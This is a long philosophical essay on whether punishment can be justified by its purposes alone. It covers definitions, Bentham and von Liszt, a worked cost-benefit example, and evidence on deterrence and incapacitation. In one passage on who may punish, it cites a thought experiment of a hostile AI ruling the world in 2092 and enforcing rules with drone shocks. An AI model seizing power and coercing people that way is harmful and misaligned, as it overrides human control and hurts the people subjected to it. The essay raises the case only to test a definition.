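# Can punishment be justified by its purposes alone?

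## What punishment is and what its justification must explain

To punish people is to deliberately impose something unwelcome on them for what they have done wrong. Parents, schools and armies all do it, but philosophers have written mostly about the criminal law, because a state can punish people by taking their liberty, their money and, in some countries, their lives. Such treatment would ordinarily be wrong, and the problem of punishment is to explain what, if anything, makes it permissible. Two kinds of answer have dominated. Consequentialists justify punishment by its effects, above all a reduction in crime. Retributivists hold that punishment is a fitting response to wrongdoing because the wrongdoer deserves it.

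### The elements of punishment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, last revised March 2026) says that punishment probably can't be defined exactly, but it gives a working description that few theorists would find strange. Broadened slightly to include punishers other than the state, the description is that punishment is a burden someone intentionally imposes, as condemnation, on a supposed wrongdoer for a supposed wrong, while claiming the authority to do so. Punishment is one kind of sanction, which is any burden that rule-makers attach to breaking a rule, whether or not it expresses condemnation.

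Condemnation was a later addition to the definition of punishment. What Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, describes as the classical definition came from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who drew on Antony Flew. In Hart's standard case, people other than the offender intentionally administer something unpleasant to an actual or supposed offender, for an offence against legal rules, under an authority set up by the legal system. A parking ticket meets all of these conditions. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg criticised the classical definition in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965). According to *Punishment as Language*, his complaint was that it leaves out the symbolic meaning that separates a punishment from a mere penalty. The philosopher Nathan Hanna reports that Feinberg concluded that a definition of legal punishment needs both condemnation and "hard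 treatment", the part that is burdensome apart from any condemnation, such as confinement or a fine.

Six cases show what each element contributes.

| Case | Intended as a burden? | Condemns? | For a supposed wrong? | Claimed authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison term | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parking ticket | Yes, if meant to deter | Usually not | For a breach of a rule | Yes |
| Income tax | No | No | No | Yes |
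| Quarantine | No | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Court-ordered compensation | No | No | Often | Yes |
| Private revenge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The parking ticket is the least secure of these examples. Course notes from Pomona College record the objection that drivers who take a disabled person's bay pay a fine and other people resent them for what they did. So the form of a burden does not determine whether it is a punishment. A fine is a punishment if those who impose it mean it as condemnation, but the same sum can be a mere charge if they do not.

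Ordinary quarantine is easy to distinguish from punishment because it does not respond to a wrong. Thomsen discusses a harder case. A rowdy crowd ignores the biohazard signs at an abandoned laboratory, holds a party there and may have caught an infection that makes people violent. Tests are unreliable and symptoms can take a year to appear, so the government confines the partygoers in the only suitable building, a disused maximum-security prison. Here an authority responds to wrongdoing with severe hardship. It still seems odd to call this punishment, probably because the government wants to contain the infection and has no purpose for the hardship itself.

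Hoskins, in *Collateral Legal Consequences and Criminal Sentencing*, turns that thought into a test by asking whether the treatment would still achieve its purpose if nobody minded it. Compensation would still repay the victim, and stolen goods would still get back to their owner. But a prison sentence would have failed if people thought of it as a luxury. The test also applies to bans. A rule that keeps a convicted fraudster away from other people's money works just as well if the fraudster never wanted such a job, so it need not be a punishment. Taking away an offender's vote protects nobody, and its usual defence is that it marks a breach of civic trust, so it looks like a punishment. The distinction matters in sentencing. In 2016 a United States federal judge, Frederic Block, gave a defendant a year's probation where the sentencing guidelines recommended 33 to 41 months in prison, because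 he regarded the legal disabilities that would follow her conviction as further punishment. Hoskins thinks judges should reduce a sentence for such consequences only where they are punitive.

Defining punishment partly by intention raises a difficulty. Thomsen imagines two judges who send two equally guilty offenders to the same prison for three years. One judge intends all the miseries of prison life, while the other intends only the loss of liberty. It would be strange to conclude that the first offender received a harsher punishment. This seems to count against relying on the individual judge's intention more than against requiring intention at all, since the lawmakers who chose imprisonment as the response to the crime chose it as a burden, whatever a particular judge was thinking.

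Private revenge meets every condition for punishment except authority, and theorists disagree about whether that should disqualify it. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, the introduction to a new edition of Hart's essays, points out that friends, spouses and business partners punish one another all the time, and he sees no reason to call these cases second-rate. He leaves open whether a punisher must at least purport to have authority. Thomsen does not find it odd to say that a lynch mob punishes its victim. The definition above requires only that the punisher claim authority, not that the punisher have it. A mob that claims to be carrying out justice for the town therefore punishes, though it has no right to. A man who breaks his rival's windows to get even is only taking revenge, because he claims no authority to do it.

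The word "supposed" is there for a similar reason. Some writers have said that nobody can punish an innocent person, because punishment by definition falls on the guilty. Hart called this move the "definitional stop". Even if locking up an innocent person is not punishment, officials might still do it, and a theory has to permit or forbid it. MirzaeiGhazi (2024), in *Punishment Moralism*, gives the two usual reasons for keeping the definition separate from the ethics: to avoid confusion and to avoid assuming at the outset that punishment can be justified.

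### Why an intended burden needs more justification

Punishment troubles people more than taxation does partly because it can be severe, but also because the state intends it to burden and condemn. Hoskins observes that a short probation order or a small fine may weigh less on someone than civil damages or a pandemic lockdown, yet criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt even when the sentence at stake is modest. He argues that this is because the state commits a distinct wrong when it aims a condemnatory burden at someone who has done nothing to warrant it. He concedes that civil courts have also sometimes asked for unusually strong proof when the stakes were very high, so severity matters too.

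Intending to burden someone and condemning them may each make punishment harder to justify than taxation. A tax official can hope that the taxpayer will never miss the money, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* notes that it would be better if a government could raise the same revenue without burdening anyone. A punisher cannot share that hope, because punishment is meant to burden the person punished. Condemnation also makes errors worse. A refund corrects an overcharge, but someone whom a court has wrongly fined as an offender also needs the accusation withdrawn.

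Philosophers dispute whether intended harm is worse than merely foreseen harm. Thomsen notes that the distinction faces powerful objections. Gardner treats its basis as unresolved, though he thinks that anyone who denies it has little reason left to worry more about criminal courts than about tax offices. A strict consequentialist who counts a month of misery the same however it comes about has to explain the greater worry about criminal courts differently, perhaps by how easily officials abuse a power to hurt people on purpose.

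### Hart's three questions

Hart thought that people who ask whether punishment is justified are usually asking several questions at once. He distinguished why a society should have an institution of punishment at all, whom officials may punish, and how much punishment they may impose. He called the first the question of the "general justifying aim" and grouped the other two under "distribution". One principle may not answer all three questions, and Hart himself used more than one. He held that the aim of punishment was to reduce future wrongdoing, and that a separate value reserved punishment for the guilty.

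The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the form of punishment to the list. It says philosophers neglect this question, such as why offenders should go to prison rather than do community service, as opposed to the question of how much to punish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the question of whether punishing people violates their rights. This question exposes a weakness in Hart's label. Calling an aim "justifying" suggests that a valuable enough aim is sufficient, but if punishment violates the rights of the people punished, it may be wrong however much good it does.

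Keeping the questions apart also explains why the two traditional camps often argue without addressing each other's question. In *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment*, Benn (1958) argued that retributivists are strongest on why a court should punish a particular person, and utilitarians on why anyone should maintain the institution of punishment. Each camp went wrong by applying its answer to both questions. Benn also thought that only an institution's advantages could ultimately justify it, so retributivists had no answer to the question about the institution.

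That last step is too quick, because retributivists, as Gardner reads them, do name an advantage. They think it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer in proportion to their guilt, and a society could set out to produce that suffering. Hart understood this view and thought it immoral. He and the retributivists therefore disagree about what counts as a good, and the familiar contrast between "forward-looking" and "backward-looking" theories obscures this.

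### Three theses

Purposive reasoning justifies an act by the end it serves, how well it serves that end, and its drawbacks compared with those of the alternatives. Gardner's point implies that the ends must be goods one can recognise without first settling what anybody deserves, such as fewer burglaries or an offender's reform. If deserved suffering could count as an end, retributivism would become another purposive theory and there would be nothing left to argue about. The classic source for this way of thinking is the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that "all punishment in itself is evil" and that only the prospect of excluding some greater evil could excuse it.

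Someone who thinks punishment can be justified can take one of three positions. On the pure purposive view, ends and means determine everything about punishment, including its limits. On the constrained purposive view, only good ends give reasons to punish, but independent moral limits forbid some ways of pursuing them. Positive retributivists hold that desert, meaning what a person merits for what they did, is itself a reason to punish, whatever the consequences.

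Suppose a town suffers a run of bicycle thefts, and a widely reported twenty-year sentence for one thief would stop them. On the pure view, the judge should weigh the thief's lost years and the cost of the cell against the thefts prevented, look for a less harmful or less expensive method, and pass the sentence if its benefits outweigh its harms and costs. Defenders of this view will expect that they almost never do. On the constrained view, preventing theft is still the only reason to sentence the thief to anything, but it may be impermissible to imprison someone for twenty years over a bicycle, even to prevent more thefts. A positive retributivist would add that the court has some reason to punish the thief, much more mildly, even if no one would ever hear of it and it would prevent no later theft.

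The claim that purposes alone can justify punishment may mean that purposes are the only considerations that bear on punishment (the pure view), or that they are the only ones that count in its favour (the constrained view). Someone can consistently reject the first and accept the second. The objection that purposive reasoning would permit savage sentences, or the punishment of innocent people, applies only to the pure view, but a retributivist has to refute both.

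It is also possible that all three are false. Abolitionists hold that nothing justifies legal punishment and that societies should replace it. Some would give up the idea of crime as well and speak of conflicts, which the people involved should settle with a mediator's help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contains the strong objection that treating a violent husband and the wife he beats as two parties to a conflict betrays her. But this objection does not justify punishment. A court could try the husband, find him guilty and publicly condemn what he did without imposing any hard treatment, which is the part of punishment that most needs defending. Purposive reasoning can itself lead to abolition, because it makes the justification of punishment depend on whether punishment works and whether something gentler would work as well.

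### Who is punishing

A justification of punishment by its purposes covers the end, the means and the alternatives, but not who may punish. Suppose a householder catches a burglar, has excellent evidence of his guilt, and locks him in the cellar for six months, and burglaries in the street stop as a result. If six months in a public prison would have been right because of the same good effects, it is not obvious why six months in the cellar is wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full account must explain, among other things, why the state may punish and why victims may not punish offenders themselves or hire someone else to do it.

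The same holds for punishers who are not human. Hart's definition required "human beings", which Thomsen finds strange, since intelligent aliens could presumably punish people too. He also imagines a hostile AI that rules the world in 2092 and enforces its rules with electric shocks from drones, longer and stronger for graver breaches. He stipulates that the AI can form intentions but has no moral sense, so its shocks express no condemnation. Thomsen thinks that some people would still call them punishment. On the definition above they are only sanctions, but that makes them neither easier nor harder to justify. If a correct calculation of ends, means and drawbacks is enough to justify a legislature's sanction, it seems to be enough to justify a neighbour's or a machine's. Anyone who disagrees needs either a purposive reason, such as the errors private punishers would make and the fear they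 would cause, or a different kind of reason, about who has the authority to act on the calculation.

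## What weighing means and ends requires of a sanction

Bentham worked out this calculation in unusual detail. *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), starts from the claim that laws should increase the community's total happiness. Bentham calls punishment an evil because, like crime, it makes somebody unhappy, and he uses the word "mischief" for both.

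### Bentham's four cases

Bentham described four kinds of case in which a legislator should not punish. In one kind, punishment is groundless because the act did no harm on balance. Acts done with consent usually fall here, because someone who freely agrees to a thing is the best judge of whether it hurts him. So do acts that prevent more harm than they cause, such as pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading. An offence would also belong here if its victims were certain to receive full compensation, but Bentham thought nobody could guarantee that, so he treated compensation only as a reason to punish less.

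A punishment is inefficacious if it cannot prevent the act. A law cannot deter people if it is passed after they have acted, or if it is never published. Threats do not influence infants, the insane or the very drunk. Nor do they influence someone who doesn't realise what he is doing, someone who faces a worse evil if he obeys the law, or someone whose hand another person pushes.

Most people would excuse these offenders because they did not choose to do wrong. For Bentham, this matters only to the extent that it means a threat could not have influenced them. Hart objected that Bentham's attempt to derive the excuses from the effects of punishment fails, because it shows only that the threat would not have deterred the insane offender. Punishing him might still deter others, including sane people who hope to pass for insane. Bentham comes close to conceding this in a footnote, where he says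 that infancy and intoxication cannot bring complete immunity in practice because courts have trouble establishing who was in that state. He adds that punishing such people would be plainly improper if the facts were certain. But they never will be, so on his approach the excuse of drunkenness has to depend partly on how many sober offenders would falsely claim it.

A punishment is unprofitable if it does more harm than it prevents. Usually this depends on the type of offence, but Bentham also lists special circumstances: an exceptional number of people may have offended at once, the punishment may outrage the public or a foreign government, or the community may badly need one offender's services. A town's only surgeon might therefore escape a sentence that a clerk would serve for the same crime, because patients would suffer without him. Bentham does not suggest that the surgeon is less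 guilty.

Finally, a punishment is needless if something that causes less suffering would work as well. Bentham's example is the spreading of harmful doctrines. Other people will generally have an interest in refuting them, and a government that feels obliged to join in should publish a reply rather than punish those who spread them.

### Von Liszt and the individual offender

Bentham thought the most important effect of punishment was the example it set, because for every offender many other people are tempted to offend. The German criminal lawyer Franz von Liszt concentrated on the offender. In his Marburg lecture, published in 1882 as *Der Zweckgedanke im Strafrecht* ("The Idea of Purpose in Criminal Law"), he argued that the state should reform offenders who need reform and are capable of it, deter occasional offenders who do not need reform, and make habitual offenders harmless if nothing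 will reform them. *Zweckgedanke, Social Defence and Transnational Criminal Law* (Härter, 2020) traces these ideas through the international network of criminologists that formed around von Liszt.

If the purpose of a sentence is to change or contain a particular person, it is hard to see why its length should depend on what that person did. Von Liszt drew this conclusion, and Baurmann, in *Kriminalpolitik ohne Mass*, quotes him as wanting punishment to be proportionate to the offender's criminal disposition, with the offence serving mainly as evidence of it. Von Liszt also saw that a judge who has watched a defendant for a few hours knows little about his character. He therefore proposed that judges leave the length of sentences open and that prison boards observe the punishment's effects and decide when it had achieved its purpose.

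Von Liszt complained that German law was deplorably mild and that its courts were even milder. He opposed short prison sentences because he thought them useless and harmful, and said explicitly that he did not think them too harsh. Bentham had been warier of incapacitation because he thought it hard to stop people from doing harm without also stopping them from doing good.

Elsewhere von Liszt called criminal law the barrier that criminal policy may not cross, and the criminal code the "magna charta" of the criminal. Taken at face value, these remarks move him from the pure purposive view to the constrained one, since policy would supply the reasons for punishing and law would set independent limits. Baurmann warns against giving them much weight. They are rare in von Liszt's work, and he thinks later admirers repeated them so often because they make the programme look more liberal than it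 was. The barrier would also have protected some people much better than others, since von Liszt's insistence that the state wait until someone had committed a crime does little for a prisoner whose sentence has no fixed end.

Baurmann gives a reason for tying sentences to acts that does not rely on desert. People can usually choose what they do more easily than they can choose what sort of person to be. If sentences depend on acts, people can foresee what the state will do to them and plan accordingly. They may also have whatever character they like, as long as they obey the law. Wolfgang Naucke believed that von Liszt's disregard for offenders followed from purposive thinking itself. Baurmann's point suggests that this claim is too strong, because being able to plan one's life is a benefit that a purposive reasoner can weigh like any other. Von Liszt gave it hardly any weight, but he could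 have given it more and still reasoned purposively.

### Three tests and an example

Bentham's cases can be restated as three tests. The effectiveness test requires that there be a harm to prevent and that the sanction prevent some of it, which rules out groundless and inefficacious punishments. The necessity test requires that no less harmful means would serve the end equally well, which rules out needless ones. The net benefit test requires that the sanction's benefits outweigh its disadvantages, which rules out unprofitable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives almost the same conditions for any consequentialist justification of punishment.

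An invented example shows how the tests work together. Suppose that an offence does 10 units of harm and that, without any sanction, people in a town would commit it 1,000 times a year. The courts could punish a quarter of offences. The town is considering a mild sanction that does 8 units of harm for each person punished, a harsh one that does 16, and better street lighting, which costs the equivalent of 500 units in total and punishes nobody.

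| Measure | Offences a year | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild sanction | 800 | 2,000 | 1,600 | +400 |
| Harsh sanction | 780 | 2,200 | 3,120 | −920 |
| Street lighting | 850 | 1,500 | 500 | +1,000 |

The mild sanction prevents 200 offences, which saves 2,000 units of harm. The courts punish a quarter of the remaining 800 offenders, so 200 people suffer 8 units of harm each. The harsh sanction prevents the most crime of the listed options but is still the worst choice. Compared with the mild one, it prevents 20 more offences, which saves 200 units of harm, but its punishments inflict 1,520 more. People who support a severe sentence because it "works" have usually considered only how much crime it prevents, shown in the third column.

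The mild sanction passes the necessity test against street lighting, because lighting prevents only 150 offences and so does not serve the end equally well. It also passes the net benefit test, because 2,000 is more than 1,600. Yet a town that chose the sanction over the lighting would be 600 units worse off. The tests as stated therefore allow a sanction that a purposive reasoner ought to reject. To fix this, the net benefit test should be comparative, requiring a sanction to have a greater net benefit than every available alternative, including less effective ones. Bentham's definitions of "needless" and "unprofitable" do not strictly require this, but his principle does, since he wanted the law to produce as much happiness as it could.

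The town could also do both. Suppose it has already installed the lights, and 850 offences a year remain. If the mild sanction again removes a fifth of them, offences fall to 680 and the combined figure is +1,340, better than lighting alone. But the lights may already have deterred the people who would have responded to the threat. If the sanction reduces offences only to 760, the combined figure is +380, and the town should keep the lights and drop the sanction. Adding the sanction is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about 142 further offences. Its value therefore depends on what else is already in place, and a study of its effects in a poorly lit town may be of little use in predicting its effects in a well-lit one.

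Marina Beraha's *Utilitarianism and Prison Abolition* (2026) points out a stranger consequence of the necessity test. Bentham observed that only the idea of punishment deters anyone, so it is the apparent punishment that sets an example. A convincing pretence would then deter as well as a real prison sentence and hurt far less. A government probably could not keep such a secret for long, and a public that discovered it would probably stop believing in real punishments too. But this reply makes the objection to sham punishment depend entirely on the risk of discovery.

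### Which ends and whose suffering

The figures in the table look objective because the example stipulates them. In practice someone has to decide what to include.

Weighing a punishment against its ends requires first choosing which ends count. Apart from example, Bentham recognised the reform of offenders and their "disablement", or taking away their power to offend. He also thought it good for a punishment to give victims and other angry people some satisfaction, provided this required no extra punishment. He would not punish for that purpose alone, because he believed the pleasure could never equal the pain. He gives no evidence for this, and with a large enough audience it might be false. Anyone who wants to rule out punishment as entertainment, however many people would enjoy it, has to say that such pleasures do not count. That is a judgement about ends, and measuring pleasure and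 pain cannot settle it. Retributivists make the opposite kind of judgement when they treat deserved suffering as a good in itself.

Other candidates are less controversial but still need care. Punishment may reassure people who fear crime, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, well-informed people will feel reassured only if crime actually falls. It may also satisfy a demand for revenge that would otherwise lead to private violence. Beraha would limit the state to reducing suffering rather than increasing happiness, because officials who believe they know what makes people happy tend to interfere in their lives. Whether a punishment is groundless also depends on a prior view of what counts as harm. A government that counted disobedience as a harm in itself would never find a punishment groundless.

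The result also depends on whose suffering is included. Bentham counted four groups: law-abiding people who give up something they would have liked to do, offenders who live in fear of being caught, offenders who undergo the punishment, and the people close to any of these. The table includes only the third group. If each of the 800 remaining offenders suffered just one unit of worry, the mild sanction would cause 2,400 units of suffering and its net benefit would fall from +400 to −400. The table also omits the income families lose when a parent goes to prison and the money taxpayers spend on imprisonment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an argument by sociologists that heavy use of imprisonment weakens a neighbourhood's informal ways of keeping order, which would lead to more crime.

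The weight given to offenders matters just as much. Beraha holds, as utilitarians generally do, that an offender's pain is as bad as anyone else's. Von Liszt described leniency towards criminals as harshness towards everyone else, which suggests different priorities. Suppose the whole burden of each sanction in the example falls on the offender. If the town ignores that burden, the harsh sanction becomes the best option, at +2,200. If it counts an offender's suffering at 60 per cent of other people's, the mild sanction scores +1,040 and narrowly beats the lighting. The lighting is best only if the town counts that suffering at more than about 62 per cent. Two towns could therefore agree on every fact about crime and punishment, calculate correctly, and still choose differently.

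### Deciding under uncertainty

Nobody planning a real sanction knows that it will prevent exactly 200 offences. The mild sanction breaks even at about 167 offences prevented. Suppose that, on the best research, it will prevent either 100 or 300, with equal probability. The net result is then either −800 or +1,600, which averages +400, the same as before. A town that goes by averages will adopt the sanction. Another town may think that it should not deliberately hurt people when there is an even chance that the policy does more harm than good. Both are weighing ends and means, and they cannot learn from the research which attitude to risk to adopt.

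Bentham and von Liszt dealt with uncertainty about individuals in ways that leave different people harmed by mistakes. Bentham would refuse drunken offenders a complete exemption because courts cannot identify them reliably, so those who really were incapable suffer for the sake of a workable rule. Von Liszt would keep the sentence open until the evidence came in, so a prisoner who is already harmless stays in prison until he can convince the board of it. A third approach requires whoever wants to punish to produce the evidence, and gives the accused or the prisoner the benefit of the doubt. This protects offenders at some risk to their possible victims.

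### Prison on the scales

Recent writers who accept the purposive tests disagree about what those tests imply. The American legal scholar Adam Kolber defends a purely consequentialist approach in *Punishment for the Greater Good* (2024). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the book as a recent account of the view that punishment must be a cost-effective means to some independent good. Kolber asks whether it is right to imprison people now, with courts and prisons as they are, and he thinks consequentialism can answer that better than standard retributivism can. Beraha also starts from consequentialism but concludes that utilitarians should want to abolish prisons.

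Beraha applies Bentham's conditions to imprisonment. Prison must prevent more suffering than it causes, and it must cause as little as possible for the result it achieves. On her reading, decades of research into deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation have been discouraging, while the harm prison does is very large. Nearly 2 million people were incarcerated in the United States in 2023, and 5.5 million were under some form of penal control, including probation and parole. Relatives lose wages, pay legal bills and travel long distances for visits. Beraha also rejects the common defence that prison is a last resort. The failure of every other measure does not show that prison succeeds, since prison might fail too.

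Beraha's alternative comes from a neglected part of Bentham's own work. His *Principles of Penal Law* discusses "indirect legislation", meaning measures that prevent people from wanting to commit crimes. He recommended poor relief, help with employment, education and the spread of knowledge. Beraha adds restorative responses to wrongdoing, and argues that modern abolitionists have been asking for much the same things without noticing that Bentham had done so first. She acknowledges that he also supported workhouses and designed the panopticon, a prison built for constant surveillance.

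Beraha's argument fairly challenges anyone who defends prisons by their results without comparing them with alternatives. But it does not establish the case for abolition, as the street lighting example helps show. Beraha says nobody has shown that prison is the least painful way to prevent crime. Even if that is true, it does not follow that a particular alternative is less painful, and an abolitionist who relies on these tests needs to estimate what would happen to crime without prisons. Poor relief and education are also compatible with prisons. A country could adopt all of Bentham's indirect measures and still find that imprisoning some offenders prevented enough further harm to be worth it.

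Totals are a poor guide here too. A prison system might do more harm than good because it holds many people who should not be there, even though confining a few very dangerous people is clearly worthwhile. The purposive response would be to release the first group, which in the United States might mean most prisoners, and keep the second. An abolitionist could answer that confining dangerous people to protect others need not be punishment, just as quarantine is not. They would then no longer be punished, but they would still be locked up, and the same three tests would apply to their confinement.

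Beraha also moves quickly from prison to punishment in general, reasoning that no prison abolitionist wants to replace prison with another state punishment. But what abolitionists want doesn't show that other punishments would fail the tests. Fines and community service burden offenders and everyone else far less than imprisonment does, so they could pass even if prison failed.

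## Whether punishment achieves its ends

Whether a fine, a probation order or a prison sentence passes the three tests depends largely on how it affects crime, which is hard to determine. Governments often toughen sentences because crime is rising, so a simple comparison can make it look as if the tougher sentences caused the rise. Researchers therefore look for experiments, or for policies that happened to treat similar people differently. They also have to separate three ways in which punishment might work. The threat may deter people, prison may physically stop them from offending outside, and the experience may change how they behave afterwards.

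### Deterrence

Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) reports that studies of police presence consistently find that more police, or police deployed differently, deter crime. Studies of lengthening prison sentences that are already long find a modest deterrent effect at most. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on another of Nagin's essays, states that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

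"Certainty" here mostly means the certainty of getting caught. A man who sees a police car outside a shop may decide not to rob it. For someone who justifies punishment by its purposes, this is the best kind of deterrence, because it works without making any offender suffer. Punishment may still be necessary, though, because the police car might deter nobody if arrest never led to anything unpleasant.

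Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, suggests that the certainty of punishment may matter more than its severity partly because people also fear consequences outside the courts, such as other people's censure. If a shoplifter mainly dreads her family finding out, doubling the sentence adds little to what she fears. Nagin is also more doubtful than Tyler about the value of swift punishment. People would generally rather pay a fine later, but a person who faces prison may sensibly want to get it over with.

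California's three-strikes law provides a test of whether extremely severe sentences deter crime. *Lethal Effects of Three Strikes* (Marvell and Moody, 2001) reports that 24 American states passed such laws between 1993 and 1995. Most require a life sentence, with no release for at least 25 years, on a third conviction for a serious violent crime. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compares Californians who had two strikes with others who were tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. If luck largely decided which conviction a defendant received, the two groups should be alike except for the threat of a third-strike sentence. Those with two strikes went on to commit substantially less crime. Helland and Tabarrok made the same comparison in states without these laws, to check that the gap was not due to differences between the people in the two groups.

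So a big enough threat can change what some experienced offenders do, but Tabarrok thought it less clear whether the law was a good one. In Marginal Revolution's *Measuring Criminal Spillovers* (2009), he described a further study with Helland of whether offenders had simply left California. The state's attorney general had welcomed the departure of parolees as a positive consequence of the law. But if those offenders commit burglaries in another state, a calculation that includes everyone's suffering has to count the victims there.

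Marvell and Moody compared trends across states and found that three-strikes laws were associated with 10 to 12 per cent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 per cent more in the long run. They argue that a robber who already faces a life sentence has little more to lose by killing a witness. They also found little evidence that the laws reduced other crime enough to compensate. The long-run figure is surprisingly large, and since the states passed their laws within three years of one another, some other change in those states could account for part of it. The explanation is still plausible, because raising the penalty for robbery narrows the gap between it and the penalty for murder.

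The best evidence that severity matters comes from Italy. In July 2006 the Italian parliament relieved its overcrowded prisons by cutting three years from most prisoners' sentences, and almost 22,000 people left prison on 1 August. Anyone who received a new sentence of more than two years for a crime committed in the next five years would also have to serve the time the pardon had cancelled. Two burglars with three-year sentences, one who entered prison two years before the pardon and one who entered a year before, would go home on the same day. But if each later received such a sentence, the first would serve an extra 12 months and the second an extra 24.

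Drago, Galbiati and Vertova used that accident of timing in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (2009). Of the 20,950 former prisoners they studied, 11.5 per cent were back in prison on a new charge within seven months. Each extra month of suspended sentence lowered a person's chance of returning by 0.16 percentage points. Everyone in the study was free, so the difference cannot be due to some of them being locked up. Drago and colleagues estimated that raising the expected sentence by half would cut reoffending over seven months by about 35 per cent.

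This large effect is compatible with Nagin's conclusion that severity matters little, because his conclusion concerns additions to sentences that are already long. The Italian threats averaged about 14 months, and each was a definite consequence of the person's own next crime. Drago and colleagues found little or no effect on people whose original sentences had exceeded 69 months, who had presumably committed more serious crimes. They also warned that the result might not apply to people who had never been to prison.

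The design also cannot separate the effect of the threat from the effect of time served. Among people with the same original sentence, anyone who faced an extra month in prison for reoffending had also served one month less. The 35 per cent figure assumes that time served makes no difference to later offending. If longer stays make people more likely to reoffend, some of the improvement came from the shorter stay, and the figure overstates the effect of the threat. If longer stays make people less likely to reoffend, the figure understates it.

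Even taken at face value, the result does not make longer sentences worthwhile. Suppose a parliament adds one month to the sentence that each of 1,000 such people would face for a new crime. Over seven months, one or two fewer of them would return to prison. About 113 would still return, and if each served the extra month, they would together spend more than nine additional years in prison. The Italian pardon had a better trade-off, because the extra months people faced for a new crime replaced months they would otherwise have spent in prison.

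Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, is more sceptical about severity, concluding that tougher sentences "hardly deter crime". He reviewed about three dozen studies, all based on experiments or near-experiments, and obtained or reconstructed the data for eight. He found significant problems of method in seven of the eight and came to interpret four of them very differently. These problems are a reason to have less confidence in the studies he couldn't re-examine, whatever they concluded. He wrote the review for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was already funding campaigns to reduce imprisonment, so he was checking a view his employer held.

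### Swift and certain sanctions on probation

If certainty matters more than severity, courts might do better with mild punishments that reliably follow each violation. Hawaii's HOPE programme tried this with people on probation. Judges warned them at the start, tested them for drugs, and responded to every violation quickly but not harshly. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported encouraging results in a 2009 evaluation, and courts elsewhere began to copy the programme.

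Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues then ran a much broader test, reported in *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment* (2016). They randomly assigned more than 1,500 people to HOPE or ordinary probation in four counties, one each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of programme evaluations, one of the main goals was to see whether the Hawaiian success would recur. It did not, as the two groups had largely similar arrest records, and courts at two sites revoked probation more often for people on HOPE. A trial of a comparable programme in Delaware had consistent results. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), adds that HOPE cost significantly more over six months.

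This should lower confidence in a programme that had looked like the best application of deterrence research, but it is weaker evidence against the research itself. HOPE made a response to a failed drug test or a missed appointment more certain, whereas the researchers counted arrests for new crimes, and a burglar on HOPE was not obviously more likely to be caught burgling. The comparison group was also on probation and faced sanctions, so the trial measured only what HOPE added to ordinary probation. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* reports that Lattimore's team advised courts to consider carefully how their existing probation worked, but did not tell them to avoid such programmes.

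### Incapacitation

The Italian pardon also made it possible to measure how much crime prison prevents simply by holding people. Buonanno and Raphael (2013), in *Incarceration and Incapacitation*, used monthly national crime figures from 2004 to 2008. The pardon cut the number of prisoners from 103 to 66 per 100,000 residents, and reported crime jumped at the same time. From this increase, they calculated that imprisoning one person for a year had prevented 14 to 18 reported crimes. Those released faced extra prison time if they reoffended, which made them offend less, and correcting for this raised the estimate to between 17 and 21. Thefts made up 70 to 90 per cent of the increase. Most of the other clear evidence was for robbery, and the evidence of an effect on other violent crime was weaker.

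Buonanno and Raphael also found that releasing a prisoner increased crime much less in provinces where courts had been imprisoning more people.

| Prisoners per 100,000 residents before the pardon | Reported crimes prevented by a further year of imprisonment |
|---|---|
| 32 | 33 |
| 59 | 28 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 160 | 9 |
| 192 | 3 (not clearly different from zero) |

The likely reason is that courts imprison the most active offenders first, so when a province imprisons more people, the additional prisoners are people who would have committed fewer crimes. In a Dutch study that Buonanno and Raphael describe, two-year sentences for repeat offenders prevented 50 to 60 reported thefts a year for each person held, but fewer in towns that used the sentence on more of their offenders. Similarly, one estimate for the United States is that an additional year of imprisonment prevented about 14 serious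 reported crimes between 1978 and 1990, and about 3 between 1991 and 2004, when state imprisonment rates were on average more than twice as high.

Buonanno and Raphael also estimated that the pardon saved 245 million euros, while the additional thefts and robberies cost between 466 million and 2.2 billion. That is a loss of 10,000 to 60,000 euros per released prisoner per year. The savings include only food and other daily support, because a temporary release does not let a government close prisons or dismiss their staff. They also exclude the value of freedom to the people released. On all of these estimates, someone who values a prisoner's year of liberty at more than 60,000 euros, and counts it like anyone else's, should approve of the pardon, and someone who gives that liberty no weight should condemn it.

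### Reform

Doleac reports in *Encouraging Desistance from Crime* that half of the people who leave American prisons return within three years. This does not show that prison fails to reform people or makes them worse, because courts choose whom to imprison partly by how likely they seem to reoffend. Comparing former prisoners with people who received probation has the same flaw, since the two groups differed before sentencing.

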